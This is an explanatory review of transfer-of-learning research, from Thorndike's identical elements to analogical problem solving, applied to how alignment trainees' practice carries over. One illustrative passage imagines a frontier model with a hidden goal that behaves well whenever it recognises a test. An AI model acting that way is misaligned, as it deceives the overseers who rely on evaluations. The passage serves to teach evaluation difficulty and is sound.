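# Near and Far Transfer of Learning, and What It Predicts for Training Alignment Researchers

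## What transfer of learning is and how the distance between tasks is described

Transfer of learning is the effect that learning one task has on performing or learning another. Someone who can drive a car learns to drive a truck faster than someone who can't drive, and knowing Spanish makes Italian easier to learn. Psychologists have run experiments on transfer since 1901. Most formal education depends on transfer, because schools use exercise books and tests to teach what they hope people will later use at home or at work.

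People who train for AI alignment research also depend on transfer. Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend, and how to detect when they do not. Researchers may run experiments on how models learn, inspect a model's internal computation, or test its behaviour for signs of deception. Newcomers often practise on toy alignment exercises, which are small, low-stakes tasks that are usually short and have a checkable result. Someone who has done well on these exercises may later face a problem that nobody has solved, where a good deal depends on the answer. How much of what they learned should we expect to carry over?

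The source task is the task a person practises, and the target task is the later task on which an experimenter measures the effect of that practice. Transfer is near when the two tasks are similar in content and setting, and far when they differ in content, setting or both. In *Transfer of Learning*, Perkins and Salomon (1992) illustrate near transfer with a garage mechanic who repairs the engine of a new car model built much like earlier ones. They illustrate far transfer with a chess player who applies the principle of controlling the centre to investments or a military campaign.

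Earlier learning can also make performance on the target task worse, as when people learning a language carry over the sounds and word order of their native language. This is called negative transfer. Perkins and Salomon think it is mostly a problem early on, because learners correct for it with experience. But learners can only do this if they find out about their mistakes.

All learning involves a little transfer, since no later occasion exactly repeats the first, but the term is useful when people can do something in one setting and might fail to do it in another. For instance, pupils may solve the problems at the end of a chapter, then fail on similar problems mixed with others at the end of the course. The mathematics is the same, but the pupils can no longer guess the method from the chapter heading.

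### Formal discipline

Long before anyone tested a theory of transfer, schools had one called formal discipline, the doctrine that hard study strengthens the mind in general, as exercise strengthens a muscle. According to the history of the field in *Cognitive Psychology and Situated Learning*, its supporters believed that the mind was made up of faculties such as attention, memory and reasoning, and that improving any part of a faculty improved all of it. Memorizing Latin declensions would then give a pupil a better memory for law or business, and working through geometrical proofs would improve a pupil's reasoning about everything else. Schools could therefore justify teaching Latin even to pupils who would never need to read it.

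If the doctrine were true, far transfer would be common. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike, whose 1901 experiments with Robert Woodworth opened the field, held instead that only the components two tasks share will transfer. He agreed that Latin helps people learn French, and attributed this to the many facts people need for both. Perkins and Salomon report that when Thorndike compared students with and without Latin in 1923, those who had taken it did no better in their other subjects.

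Educators later made much the same case for computer programming as for Latin, with mostly disappointing results. Anyone who expects hard technical puzzles to produce better alignment researchers, whatever the puzzles are about, is also relying on formal discipline.

### How experimenters measure transfer

In the simplest transfer experiment, people work on task A, the source task, and the experimenter looks for an effect on task B, the target task. A fuller version starts with a pretest on the target task for everyone. The experimenter then randomly assigns people to a training group, which practises the source task, or a comparison group, which does not. Everyone then takes a post-test on the target task. Transfer is the amount by which the training group's gain exceeds the comparison group's.

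Suppose that both groups average 40 points on a reasoning test, and that after two months of chess lessons the chess group averages 55 and the comparison group 48. Eight of the chess group's fifteen points probably have nothing to do with chess, since people without lessons gained as much, perhaps because they had seen the test before. That leaves a difference of seven points between the group means. Because tests use different scales, researchers divide this difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. They call the result the effect size and write it as *d*, or as *g* when they have corrected it for small samples. If the standard deviation is 14, the effect size is 7/14, or 0.5. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.5 puts the average trained person above about 69 per cent of the comparison group.

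Random assignment matters because people who take up a demanding subject may differ from those who avoid it. Even if they don't, people often learn other things along with the subject. *Teaching Transfer* (Perkins and Salomon, 1988) gives the example of literacy. Most people learn to write at school, alongside much else that could change how they think, so comparing literate with illiterate adults reveals little about the effects of writing itself. Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole avoided this problem by studying the Vai, an African people with their own script but no accompanying tradition of formal schooling. Knowing the script made hardly any difference to performance on cognitive tests. But the Vai used it for only a few purposes, so wider uses of reading and writing might still have an effect.

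A comparison group that stays at home creates a different problem, because the people in training get attention from instructors and a reason to think they ought to improve, and they may try harder at the post-test for that reason alone. An active control group spends the same number of hours on another engaging activity, to match the attention and expectation that come with training. In the chess example, this group might take music lessons. If both groups expect to do better and only the chess players do, expectation is no longer a good explanation. The matching can still fail, because participants may guess that nobody expects music lessons to raise a reasoning score.

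Some experiments measure how much worse people perform when the task changes. In *Task, person, and experiential characteristics drive the transfer of learning* (LaFollette, Frank and colleagues, 2026), 241 adults played a game in which they planted sunflowers to collect energy and pea shooters to hold off zombies. Players started with one of two versions. In one, the colours and sizes of the suns and zombies kept the same meaning, and in the other, the meanings changed every 50 moves. After five rounds, half the players switched versions. Training under fixed rules made people efficient, but switching to changing rules disrupted their performance.

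### Nine dimensions of distance

A century after Thorndike's first experiments, reviewers of the same literature still disagreed about whether far transfer happens at all. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, blamed the confusion on researchers who had not specified how their source and target tasks differed. "Far" could mean a new subject, a new building or a gap of three years. Barnett and Ceci proposed nine dimensions for describing any case of transfer. Three describe its content, meaning what carries over, and six describe its context, meaning where and when the learner has to use it. Several of the examples below come from *Transfer*, a review written for biology teachers.

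| Dimension | What varies | Near end | Far end |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Content* | | | |
| Learned skill | How general the skill is | A fixed procedure, such as the steps of long division | A principle, such as varying one factor at a time |
| Performance change | The kind of improvement | Doing the same sums faster | Choosing a better approach to a problem |
| Memory demands | How much the learner must bring to mind unprompted | Carrying out a method that the question names | Recalling several methods, seeing which one fits and carrying it out |
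| *Context* | | | |
| Knowledge domain | Subject matter | From plant biochemistry to biodiversity | From plant biochemistry to climate policy |
| Physical context | Place | From one classroom to the next | From a classroom to a family gathering |
| Temporal context | Time since learning | Later in the same session | Years later |
| Functional context | What the task is for | From homework to an exam | From homework to choosing what to buy in a shop |
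| Social context | Who else takes part | Alone both times | Alone at first, later in a large group |
| Modality | The form in which people learn and respond | From a written quiz to a written exam | From a lecture to carving wood |

In the content rows, the far end marks a more ambitious claim about what carries over, not necessarily a greater distance. A general principle may even transfer more readily than a procedure. According to *Brief Strategy Training in Aging*, Barnett and Ceci thought transfer most likely when people go from a deep general principle to a specific task, when the trained and target tasks have similar requirements, and when the target task puts little load on memory. Memory matters because a learner has to recognise that an earlier lesson is relevant, recall it correctly and then apply it. Naming the method in the question removes most of that difficulty.

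A single instance of transfer can be near in some respects and far in others. *Transfer* gives the example of a student who learns basic genetics in an introductory course and, over the winter break, discusses with a relative the chance that the relative's child will have brown eyes. The subject matter is nearly the same, the student took the course only that semester, and one person is still explaining something to another. But the student has moved from a classroom to a family gathering, from coursework to talk about an expected baby, and from written exam answers to conversation. Calling the whole episode "near" or "far" would ignore half of these comparisons. For the same reason, Barnett and Ceci consider it misguided to estimate a single effect size for far transfer.

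### The low road and the high road

The taxonomy describes how far apart two tasks are, but not how people transfer learning between them. Perkins and Salomon distinguish two mechanisms. Low-road transfer happens when someone has practised a routine until it is almost automatic, and a new situation looks enough like a familiar one to trigger it. For example, a car driver who rents a truck sees the familiar steering wheel and windscreen and drives it much like a car.

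High-road transfer takes deliberate thought. The learner separates an idea from its original details and searches for somewhere else to use it. The search can reach forward, as when an economics student in a calculus class wonders how calculus could be used in economics, although the teacher never mentions the subject. It can also reach backward, as when another student, stuck on an economic problem, works out what the problem requires and searches past courses for something that fits. High-road transfer can connect situations that look nothing alike, but it takes time and effort, and a person may never think to try it.

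Low-road transfer mostly supports near transfer, and it can go wrong. The *Glossary* to a book on writing and transfer quotes a later remark by Perkins and Salomon that people commonly overlook what is new in a situation and apply well-practiced knowledge that does not fit it.

### A pair of alignment tasks on all nine dimensions

For example, a learner's source task might be to reverse-engineer a small transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. The network has only one or two layers and has learned a single known algorithm, such as adding hours on a clock face. The learner works out which parts of the network carry out each step, then disables a part and checks whether the answers go wrong in the way the explanation predicts. Within days, a mentor compares the explanation with the known solution.

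In the target task, the former learner works at a company that has just trained a new frontier model (one of the most capable in existence) and has to decide whether the model is pursuing a hidden goal. Good behaviour is weak evidence that it isn't, because a model with a hidden goal might behave well in any test it recognised as a test. There is no answer key, and the company is waiting to decide whether to release the model.

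The two tasks are closest in physical context and modality, since both are done at a screen and consist of writing code, reading plots and writing an explanation. Their distance in temporal context depends on the researcher, who may have finished the exercise last month or three years ago.

The two tasks are less near in knowledge domain than they first appear. Both concern the inside of a transformer and use the same technical vocabulary. But the exercise is about how a network does clock arithmetic. The later task requires deciding what would count as a goal in a network and telling a concealed goal from an absent one, and the exercise gives no practice at either.

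The two tasks are far apart in functional and social context. The exercise is for learning, and a wrong answer wastes an afternoon. At the company, a wrong answer could lead to releasing a deceptive model or holding back a harmless one. The learner probably worked alone or with a partner, whereas the researcher answers to a team and to managers, some of whom want to release the model.

As for content, how the learned skill is coded depends on what the learner took away. If it was a procedure for disabling one component and measuring the damage, it might be of little use in a network many thousands of times larger. If it was the principle that you should believe an explanation only after it has survived a test that could have refuted it, it applies to both tasks. The performance change is far because the exercise rewards a correct answer, while the release decision calls for a better approach,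 whose correctness nobody can score at the time. Memory demands are also far, because exercise sheets tend to name the technique, while the researcher at the company has to think of the candidate techniques and pick one.

Two people could therefore describe this pair differently and both be right. They would expect near transfer if they saw both tasks as looking inside transformers, and far transfer if they saw them as homework and a release decision. Fluency with the tools could plausibly carry over by the low road, since the screen looks much the same. Deciding what evidence would reveal a concealed goal needs the high road. Negative transfer is also possible. Every exercise of this kind contains a tidy algorithm to find, so a researcher used to them may stop at the first tidy explanation of the frontier model.

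### Limits of the taxonomy

The nine dimensions have no units, and nobody has established how much weight each one should have. Moving to another building and moving from homework to a release decision each change one dimension, though hardly anyone would expect them to matter equally. Counting the dimensions on which two tasks are far apart therefore does not measure the distance between them. Perkins and Salomon had already warned that "near" and "far" are intuitive notions without a strict measure, and the taxonomy divides that intuition into nine parts without providing a measure for any of them.

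Analysts can also adjust the coding to fit the results. *Transfer* uses the taxonomy to explain why one experiment succeeded and another failed. In the successful one, students applied what they had learned about bat wings to a new aircraft design. In the other, students did not transfer from one concept to another in the same section of a textbook chapter on evolution. The review codes bats and aircraft as relatively near in knowledge domain and the two textbook concepts as much farther apart. This is defensible if distance depends on shared principles, but an analyst who went by school subject would code the textbook concepts as the nearer pair. The reviewers also already knew the results of both experiments, and a coding is better evidence when the analyst makes it before seeing the results.

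Barnett and Ceci's scheme has no separate category for some differences between tasks. Two of these are stress and noise, which the National Academies list, in a discussion of training, among the ways practice differs from the daily task. Another is the presence of an answer key, which is among the largest differences between the two alignment tasks.

Transfer between two tasks can be stronger in one direction than in the other, even though the distance between them is the same both ways. *The Actor-Oriented Transfer Perspective and Its Contributions to Educational Research and Practice* (Lobato, 2012) discusses an experiment in which Miriam Bassok and Keith Holyoak taught some ninth-grade students the algebra of number sequences that grow by a constant step, and taught others the physics of constant acceleration. The two sets of formulas have the same structure. The algebra students used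 what they had learned on 72 per cent of the physics problems, but the physics students did so on only 10 per cent of the algebra problems.

Lobato is interested in the learning that the second figure does not count. The physics students solved 94 per cent of the algebra problems correctly, mostly with methods they knew before the experiment, so they were using earlier learning, but not the learning the experimenters were looking for. Lobato calls this the difference between an observer's and an actor's point of view, and found another case in an algebra class, where earlier learning led students to wrong answers. The teacher habitually said that a line "goes up by" some amount, and students came to treat slope as a difference in one quantity instead of a ratio of two. Shown a tap that had leaked 10 ounces in an hour and a quarter, they might give the slope as 10 instead of 8 ounces an hour.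 A test would record a failure to transfer, although the students had applied what the lessons had led them to notice.

Recent experiments suggest that the learner's own view of similarity helps predict transfer. Kaminske's *Learner Perceived Similarity and Transfer* describes two experiments by Menendez (2026) in which people watched a short video about metamorphosis in ladybirds and then judged which other animals change form as they grow. They also sorted pictures of animals into groups, which often differed from the biological ones. For example, they put shrimp with other sea creatures and snakes with worms. In both experiments, the closer a participant placed an animal to the ladybird, the more likely they were to extend the lesson to it. In one experiment, participants sorted the animals at the start of the first session, so the lesson could hardly have produced the groupings. A mentor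 who wants to know how far apart two alignment problems are for a particular trainee could ask the trainee to sort a set of problems.

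## Shared elements: predicting transfer from what two tasks have in common

Thorndike's theory offers a way to try to predict how much learning will transfer, which nobody can calculate from the nine dimensions. It attributes all transfer to the components that two tasks share, which he called identical elements. If you could list the components of both tasks, you could in principle predict the transfer between them before anyone had practised either, but the hard part is deciding what counts as a component.

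### Estimating areas and marking words

In one experiment from *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) asked six people to estimate the areas of about 125 pieces of paper cut into various shapes. Their only aid was a card showing squares of 1, 25 and 100 square centimetres. Each person then practised on paper rectangles of 10 to 100 square centimetres, checking the true area after each guess. After one to two thousand trials, they estimated the areas of the original pieces again, without seeing the true figures.

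Everyone improved at the task they practised. One person, T., finished practice with an average error of about 2 square centimetres. But on test rectangles of the practised shape, without the corrections, T.'s average error was 6.0, down from 9.0 before training. On triangles, circles and irregular pieces of similar size, it was 11.1, down from 15.8. Relative to where they had started, five of the six people did better on the practised shape than on the others. Two people got worse at the unfamiliar shapes, and one person's average error rose from 17 to 20.

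Changing the size of the material had a similar effect. When Thorndike and Woodworth tested four people on areas larger than those they had practised, the improvement generally shrank as the difference in size grew, except on areas above 240 square centimetres. In another experiment, W. practised judging lines of half an inch to an inch and a half, and cut the total error to 22 per cent of its starting value. On lines of 6 to 12 inches, W.'s total error rose from 7.5 inches to 11. There were signs of separate skills even within the practised range. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for an area of 41 and half that for an area of 42. In four of the six sets of judgements the experimenters examined, jumps like this were too large or too frequent to be due to chance.

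The word-marking experiments were closer to schoolwork. Thorndike and Woodworth had five people practise marking every word that contained both *e* and *s*, then tested them on words with other pairs of letters, on misspelled words, and on finding the letter A among 500 capitals. Much of the improvement did not carry over. Accuracy improved most for words containing *s* and *p* or *e* and *r*, on pages like those used in training. Each of these pairs shares a letter with the practised pair. W. also spent about 250 minutes marking English verbs, and became 30 per cent faster with half as many errors. After this practice, W. took nearly as long as before to mark other parts of speech, and errors rose from 15 to 50.

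Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that there is no general power of attention or observation for practice to strengthen. They wrote that "spread of practice occurs only where identical elements are concerned". Their examples of elements were fairly broad. One was an idea, such as what a rectangle of 49 square centimetres looks like, which a person can learn and then compare with a triangle. Another was the habit of correcting for a known bias, such as a tendency to guess too low. They thought this habit explained why the average error of one subject, Be., fell from 28.0 to 5.2 on unfamiliar shapes.

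An idea could also improve estimates more than practice did. N., who at first knew little about areas in square centimetres beyond the length of a centimetre, had an average error of 22.7 on four small test pieces. After N. looked at four sample areas for two minutes, the error fell to 8.8. Twenty-eight rounds of practice with a set of rectangles then reduced it only to 6.0.

These experiments have had more influence than their design deserves. The groups were tiny, and the area experiments had no comparison group. For the word-marking, Thorndike and Woodworth retested eight untrained people on three of the tests. These people took 5 to 14 per cent less time on the second attempt but missed more words. The pages used before and after training varied in difficulty, and the experimenters could not weigh time saved against accuracy lost. They called the experiments rough and warned against taking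 individual records too seriously. The initials also suggest that two of the people tested, T. and W., were Thorndike and Woodworth themselves, especially as T. had corrected all the work recorded so far. If so, they knew what the experiments were for.

The evidence also does not fully support the conclusion, because every test was one of near transfer. Thorndike and Woodworth left out far transfer because everyday observation and some preliminary experiments had suggested there was none. They argued that if the benefit of practice falls so quickly with small changes in the material, it must soon disappear. This follows if transfer declines steadily as tasks look less alike, but two tasks can look different and still share something important. Charles Judd soon challenged the theory with evidence that a general principle could help people on a changed task. The tests also measured what people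 could do straight after training, and Thorndike and Woodworth allowed that training might help people learn a new task faster without improving their first attempt.

### Production rules as elements

Anderson (1995) complained in *Transfer of Skills Among Programming Languages* that Thorndike never precisely defined the elements. Thorndike encouraged readers to think of them as links between a stimulus and a response, which led people to expect less transfer than there is. In the 1980s Mark Singley and John Anderson replaced these links with production rules, which are units of skill of the form "if this condition holds, do this". A rule for editing text might be "if the goal is to delete a line and the cursor is on that line, press control-K". A researcher can write out the rules for a whole task as a computer program, then count how many also appear in the program for another task.

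To compare the count with what people do, Singley and Anderson needed a measure of transfer. They used a formula devised by George Katona in 1940:

Percentage transfer = 100 × (B − T) / (B − P)

B is the time a beginner takes on the target task, T is the time taken by someone who has practised the source task, and P is the time taken by someone who has practised the target task for the same period. The top of the fraction is the time saved by practising the source task, and the bottom is the time saved by practising the target task. A result of 100 per cent means that practising the source task helped as much as practising the target. Zero means that it didn't help, and a negative result means that it made performance on the target worse.

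You predict transfer by counting how often the target task requires each rule, then working out what share of those uses involves rules that the source task also has. Frequency matters because a shared rule that people use once an hour will save them little time.

Suppose a learner has spent two days examining small neural networks with one software toolkit and now switches to another. A beginner needs 60 minutes for an exercise with the new toolkit, and someone with two days' practice on it needs 20. The exercise takes four rules: choosing a component to test (4 uses), typing the command that disables it (24 uses), typing the command that plots the result (4 uses) and comparing the result with a prediction (8 uses). Only the two commands differ between the toolkits. The other two rules are shared, but they account for only 12 of the 40 uses, so the predicted transfer is 30 per cent. The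 learner would then save 30 per cent of the 40-minute difference between the beginner and the practised user, and finish in 48 minutes. If the learner finishes in 35 minutes instead, transfer is 25/40, or 62.5 per cent, and the shared rules account for less than half of it.

### The text-editor experiment

Singley and Anderson got a similar result when they tested the theory on text editors in 1985. Taatgen (2013) describes the experiment in detail in *The Nature and Transfer of Cognitive Skills*. The participants were secretarial school students who could type well but had never used a text editor. For three hours a day over six days, they used a computer to make the corrections marked on printed pages.

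Two of the three editors, ED and EDT, were line editors, which showed one line of text at a time and required a typed command for each change. In ED, the command "s/is/was/p" replaced "is" with "was". The third, Emacs, was a screen editor, which showed a page of text and let people move a cursor around in it, as word processors do. Some students used Emacs for all six days. Others used one line editor for four days, or both line editors for two days each, before using Emacs for the last two.

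Skill with one line editor transferred almost completely to another. Students needed 115 seconds for each change on their first day with ED. On the third day, students who had used ED from the start needed 44 seconds, and those who had spent the first two days on EDT needed 46. Training on EDT therefore saved 69 of a possible 71 seconds, which is 97 per cent transfer.

To compare their results with the theory, Singley and Anderson separated planning from typing, because most of the learning was in the planning. They counted the time between the first and last keystrokes of each stage as typing, excluding pauses of more than two seconds, and the rest as planning. On this measure, transfer from the line editors to Emacs was about 62 per cent. The rules they had written for each editor, based on a 1983 analysis of text editing by other researchers, predicted about 33 per cent.

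Still, a prediction of 33 per cent is much better than one of zero, and the theory correctly predicted much more transfer between the two line editors than to Emacs. But the students carried over something that a count of shared rules left out.

### Smaller steps without content

Taatgen thinks that production rules are too large and too specific to be the elements of skill. The rule for deleting a line uses control-K in Emacs and D in EDT, so strictly these are two different rules, although only the key differs. In Taatgen's primitive elements theory, each rule is made of smaller steps that have no content of their own. Each step either compares two pieces of information or copies a piece from one place in the mind to another. The places include those for what a person is seeing, holding in mind, trying to recall and about to do.

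In an experiment where people press with their ring finger when they see the letter C, one production rule would be "if a letter appears, recall which finger goes with it". Taatgen breaks this rule into four steps: checking that the task is the right one, checking that something has appeared, copying into a memory request the instruction to look for a letter-finger pairing, and copying the letter into the same request. The steps would be the same for a task with pictures and words. Only the specific items, which Taatgen's model stores separately, would change.

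At first the learner has to recall the steps one by one, which is slow. With practice, steps that often occur together merge into larger units. The early units aren't tied to specific items, so they are useful for any task with the same sequence of steps. Eventually, the units combine with a task's specific items into a rule that works only for that task.

Taatgen gives the example of two tasks, counting from 2 to 5 and answering the question "Is a canary an animal?" To count, you recall the number after 2, check whether it is the last one, and if not, repeat the process from there. To answer the question, you recall that a canary is a bird, check whether you have reached "animal", and if not, recall what a bird is. The tasks share no subject matter, but someone who has learned to count already has many of the units needed to answer the question. Similarly, someone who can delete a line in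 one editor needs only one further learning step to do it in another.

Taatgen had a computer model learn each editor from these small steps, in the same order as the students, and applied the same transfer formula. The table gives the results for planning time.

| What people were planning | Switch | Observed transfer | Predicted from shared rules | Taatgen's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to reach the right line | ED to EDT | 87% | 68% | 81% |
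| | EDT to ED | 91% | 75% | 90% |
| | Line editors to Emacs | 61% | 39% | 66% |
| How to change the line | ED to EDT | 105% | 90% | 90% |
| | EDT to ED | 99% | 85% | 92% |
| | Line editors to Emacs | 62% | 27% | 57% |

The predictions from shared rules miss the observed figures by 20 percentage points on average, and always on the low side. Taatgen's model misses by 6.5 points. (The figure of 105 per cent means that students who switched did slightly better than those who had used EDT all along, which is probably noise.)

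The smaller steps also help explain the results of an experiment on arithmetic. In 1986 Elio had people memorize a procedure for rating water pollution, use it on 50 problems and then switch to another procedure. They were fastest at the calculations that stayed the same, as a theory of shared rules would predict. But they also had a head start when all the calculations were new, which Taatgen attributes to the content-free units.

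### Whether the theory can fail

As with the nine dimensions, an analyst who already knows the results can fit a list of shared elements to them. The analyst can explain any result by saying that the two tasks shared enough elements or too few. Thorndike and Woodworth came close to this. They credited Be.'s improvement to a habit of correcting for bias, but their theory gave them no way to predict that Be. would pick up the habit and others would not.

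Writing out the rules before looking at the results avoids the problem. Singley and Anderson's prediction for Emacs was wrong by almost half, so their version of the theory could at least be proved wrong. *Transfer between text editors* (1987) describes a more successful test with two full-screen editors that differed only in whether the user gave the action or its object first. The training times predicted by a production-rule model, based on one published in 1985, fitted the results.

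The theory can also predict no transfer. Anderson and colleagues had built software to teach three programming languages, LISP, Prolog and Pascal, each with completely different production rules. Learning to write code in one language should therefore help little with writing it in another, and they found this for both coding time and errors. However, people who had learned Prolog read the LISP instructions faster, but only in passages about concepts the languages share, such as variables and lists.

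Anderson explains this by distinguishing procedural knowledge (production rules) from declarative knowledge (facts and concepts). Production rules let people perform fluently but transfer little. Facts and concepts transfer widely, though they are slower to use. N.'s two minutes with the sample areas fit this account well. An alignment trainee who moves to a new programming language could expect to keep the concepts but have to relearn the commands.

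When programmers who already knew two languages solved a problem in one and then in the other, they spent less time planning the second program but no less time writing it. They also tended to reuse the method that had suited the first language, even when the second called for a different one.

These results support the theory, but the number of shared rules depends a lot on how the researcher describes the tasks. Anderson found that the design of the teaching software largely determined how far learning transferred, and the software's rules were fairly specific to that design. A researcher who described the same languages more abstractly might find many shared rules.

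Taatgen's theory gives the modeller even more choice. The modeller decides which of 1,188 possible comparisons and 504 possible copying steps make up a task. The software then reorders the steps to make tasks overlap as much as possible, on the assumption that people also reuse what they know. Taatgen also set the speed of learning separately for each experiment, and the fastest was ten times the slowest. With this much freedom, the theory ought to fit old results better than Singley and Anderson's did. Taatgen concedes that the modeller has some "wiggle-room" and that the theory "has not made any predictions yet, but has only modeled existing data".

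The theory's most ambitious application is to far transfer, where its evidence is weakest. Taatgen modelled two studies in which practice on memory tasks or on switching between tasks improved performance on the Stroop test, which requires people to name the ink colour of a word such as "red" printed in blue. In the model, both kinds of training strengthen steps that prepare a person before a stimulus appears and don't depend on the task's content. But several attempts to replicate a related finding, that memory training raises scores on an intelligence test, had already failed. If the far transfer in the two modelled studies was also a false positive, reproducing it would count against the model.

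The theory also suggests why far transfer might be rare even if Taatgen is right about the elements. The simulated learners start with only single steps, whereas adults have spent years counting, searching through lists and keeping things in mind, and have probably already learned many of the useful combinations. An exercise that only rehearses these combinations gives them little new to carry over. To predict transfer for a particular person, you would need to know what that person can already do, as well as what the two tasks share.

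### Practice that makes a skill more specific

If the general units are learned early and the task-specific rules late, more practice on one task should eventually produce less transfer per hour. Taatgen gave the editor model one to four blocks of 240 edits in ED before switching it to EDT or Emacs. The percentage of transfer fell as practice increased. The original experiment measured transfer between line editors on the third day but transfer to Emacs on the fifth, so some of the difference between 97 and 62 per cent could be due to the extra practice. In the simulation, however, the line editors still transferred better to each other than to Emacs.

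There is some evidence of the same decline in people, though Taatgen calls it limited. In 1994 Anderson and Fincham had people practice a task that required reasoning by analogy, and found that transfer between types of problem within the task diminished with practice. In 1993 Frensch and Geary gave people varying amounts of practice at simple addition and found little transfer to multi-column addition. They attributed this to the participants already being so good at simple addition that more practice had little general benefit. Their result is weaker evidence for a decline, because no participant was at the early stage of learning, when transfer should be greatest.

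The transfer percentage can fall even when extra practice helps. In the toolkit example, two days with the old toolkit cut the learner's time on the new one from 60 minutes to 35, which is 62.5 per cent transfer. Suppose that eight days with the old toolkit would cut that time to 33 minutes, and eight days with the new one would cut it to 10. Transfer would then be 27/50, or 54 per cent, even though the learner would be two minutes faster than after two days. The last six days of practice would mostly have improved the learner's speed with the old toolkit, which they were about to stop using.

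## Recognising which earlier lesson applies

Listing the elements that two tasks share shows what a person could reuse, but the person may not think of reusing it. Psychologists have studied this difficulty mostly with pairs of analogous problems, which differ in subject matter but have the same kind of solution.

### The fortress and the tumour

The best-known experiments use a problem from the psychologist Karl Duncker. A doctor must use rays to destroy an inoperable stomach tumour while sparing the healthy tissue around it. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the tissue they pass through, and weaker rays would affect neither. One good answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions, so that they are strong only where they meet. Only 2 of the 42 people Duncker tested reached this answer, and both needed prompting.

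In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) first gave people a story to read. In the story, a general wants to capture a fortress in the middle of a country. Many roads lead to it, but they are mined, and any large force will set off the mines. So the general splits the army into small groups, which march down different roads and arrive at the same time.

Using this story to solve the tumour problem takes several steps. Holyoak and Koh (1987), in *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, list four: representing both problems, selecting the old one as relevant, mapping the parts of one onto the other, and extending the mapping to a solution. Novick and Holyoak (1991) treat adapting the old solution as a separate step from mapping, and add learning as the last step.

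The reader first works out the tumour problem's goal, available means and obstacle. The reader then recalls the fortress story and notices that it is relevant, which is called retrieval. In the next step, mapping, the reader pairs the tumour with the fortress and the rays with the army. Gick and Holyoak suggest that people start from one similar relation, such as a target in the middle of something, and use it to find the other pairs. The solution may still need adapting, because a general can split an army by giving an order but a doctor may need several ray machines.

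Someone who gets this far may also form a schema, a description of a kind of problem and its solution without the details of any one case. Here it might be "if a strong force would do damage on its way to the target, send several weak forces from different directions at once". A later problem could then bring the schema to mind even if the person had forgotten the story about the general.

The general's problem maps onto the doctor's only at the right level of detail. The details differ, because mines would destroy the general's army, whereas the doctor's rays would themselves destroy tissue. But if the comparison is too abstract, the problems have almost nothing useful in common. One participant, for example, concluded only that the general had obtained new information, so the doctor might need some too.

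### With and without a hint

People are fairly good at mapping and adapting once they know which story to use. In one experiment, Gick and Holyoak told students that a story might help them with the tumour problem and let them look back at it. Of those given the fortress story, 76 per cent proposed at least a partial version of the converging rays, compared with 8 per cent of those given no story. Another group read about a general who split the army in the same way, but to put on a parade that the whole country could see. The solution was the same but the reason for it no longer matched the tumour problem, and 49 per cent of this group proposed at least a partial version of the rays.

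To test retrieval, Gick and Holyoak had 27 students memorise the fortress story between two unrelated stories, in what looked like a memory experiment. After a short break, the students tried the tumour problem. The instructions told 12 of them that one of the stories might give them a hint, and 11 of these (92 per cent) found the converging-rays solution. Only 3 of the other 15 (20 per cent) did. Two of those three gave partial answers and said they hadn't considered using the stories, so perhaps only one student noticed the analogy unaided.

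The students without the hint remembered the story. When asked to recall it, both groups reproduced about three-quarters of its 43 parts. The groups differed only in one sentence of instructions, so the students without the hint were also able to use the story, but they failed to connect it to the problem.

These groups were small. People did better in an experiment where they read only the fortress story, with 41 per cent finding the solution before a hint and another 35 per cent after it. Holyoak and Koh put the typical results of this research at about 10 per cent with no story, 30 per cent with a story but no hint, and 75 per cent with both. On these figures, only about 20 per cent of people retrieve the story and use it unprompted, and some of them may have guessed that the two tasks were connected because they came in the same session.

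An alignment exercise that names the technique gives an even stronger hint, so a good score on it doesn't show that the trainee would think of the technique unprompted.

### Why the right story does not come to mind

Holyoak and Koh propose that each feature a person notices in a new problem activates memories that share it. A memory comes to mind when the combined activation from all the shared features is high enough. A doctor, a patient and a tumour activate many memories, few of them military, that compete with the fortress story.

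A problem's structural features affect whether a solution works, while its surface features don't. Ideally, people would search memory by structure alone. But someone who doesn't yet understand a problem can't tell which of its features are structural, so surface features also influence what they recall.

To separate the two influences, Holyoak and Koh wrote four versions of a story about repairing the filament of a sealed lightbulb. The repairers used either lasers, which resemble X-rays, or ultrasound. In two versions, a strong beam would break the glass, much as strong rays would harm healthy tissue. In the other two, no single machine was powerful enough. In all four, the solution was to aim several weak beams from different directions. The table shows how many readers then solved the tumour problem.

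| Instrument in the story | Obstacle in the story | Solved before a hint | Solved in total, including after a hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser | A strong beam would break the glass | 69% | 75% |
| Ultrasound | A strong beam would break the glass | 38% | 81% |
| Laser | No single machine is strong enough | 33% | 60% |
| Ultrasound | No single machine is strong enough | 13% | 47% |

Replacing the laser with ultrasound roughly halved the number of people who solved the problem unprompted, but made no reliable difference to the total who solved it with or without prompting. Changing the obstacle reduced both numbers. Surface similarity mattered mainly for retrieving the earlier lesson, while structural similarity also mattered for using it. The experiment had only about 15 people in each condition. It also changed only one surface feature, so larger surface differences might well interfere with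 using the lesson too.

The technical report *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer* describes a similar split. People judged how sound an analogy was by its structure, but a computer program that matched only surface features could reproduce the order in which material came to mind. According to *Reviving inert knowledge* (Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2009), people sometimes retrieve earlier situations by their structure, but mostly by surface similarities such as characters and settings.

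A surface resemblance can help people recall a lesson days later. In another experiment by Holyoak and Koh, some psychology students had a textbook that explained the tumour problem and its solution. Three to seven days after discussing it in class, they tried to solve the lightbulb problem in a laboratory, with no mention of the course. Of these 21 students, 81 per cent proposed converging lasers, compared with one of ten whose textbook left the tumour problem out. This is strong evidence of unprompted transfer, but not of far transfer, because the two problems are similar in both surface and structure.

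### Why a second story helped more than a stated principle

In *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer* (1983), Gick and Holyoak tested whether telling people a war story's principle would help them recognise its relevance to medicine. They gave people one story and either stated the principle of converging forces or showed a diagram of it. Needham and Begg (1991) note in reviewing this work that people still rarely transferred the principle unprompted.

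A second story was about a fire chief who puts out a burning shed by having neighbours surround it and throw their buckets of water all at once. People who read both stories, summarised them and described how they were alike then solved the tumour problem more often than people who had read one of the stories and an unrelated one.

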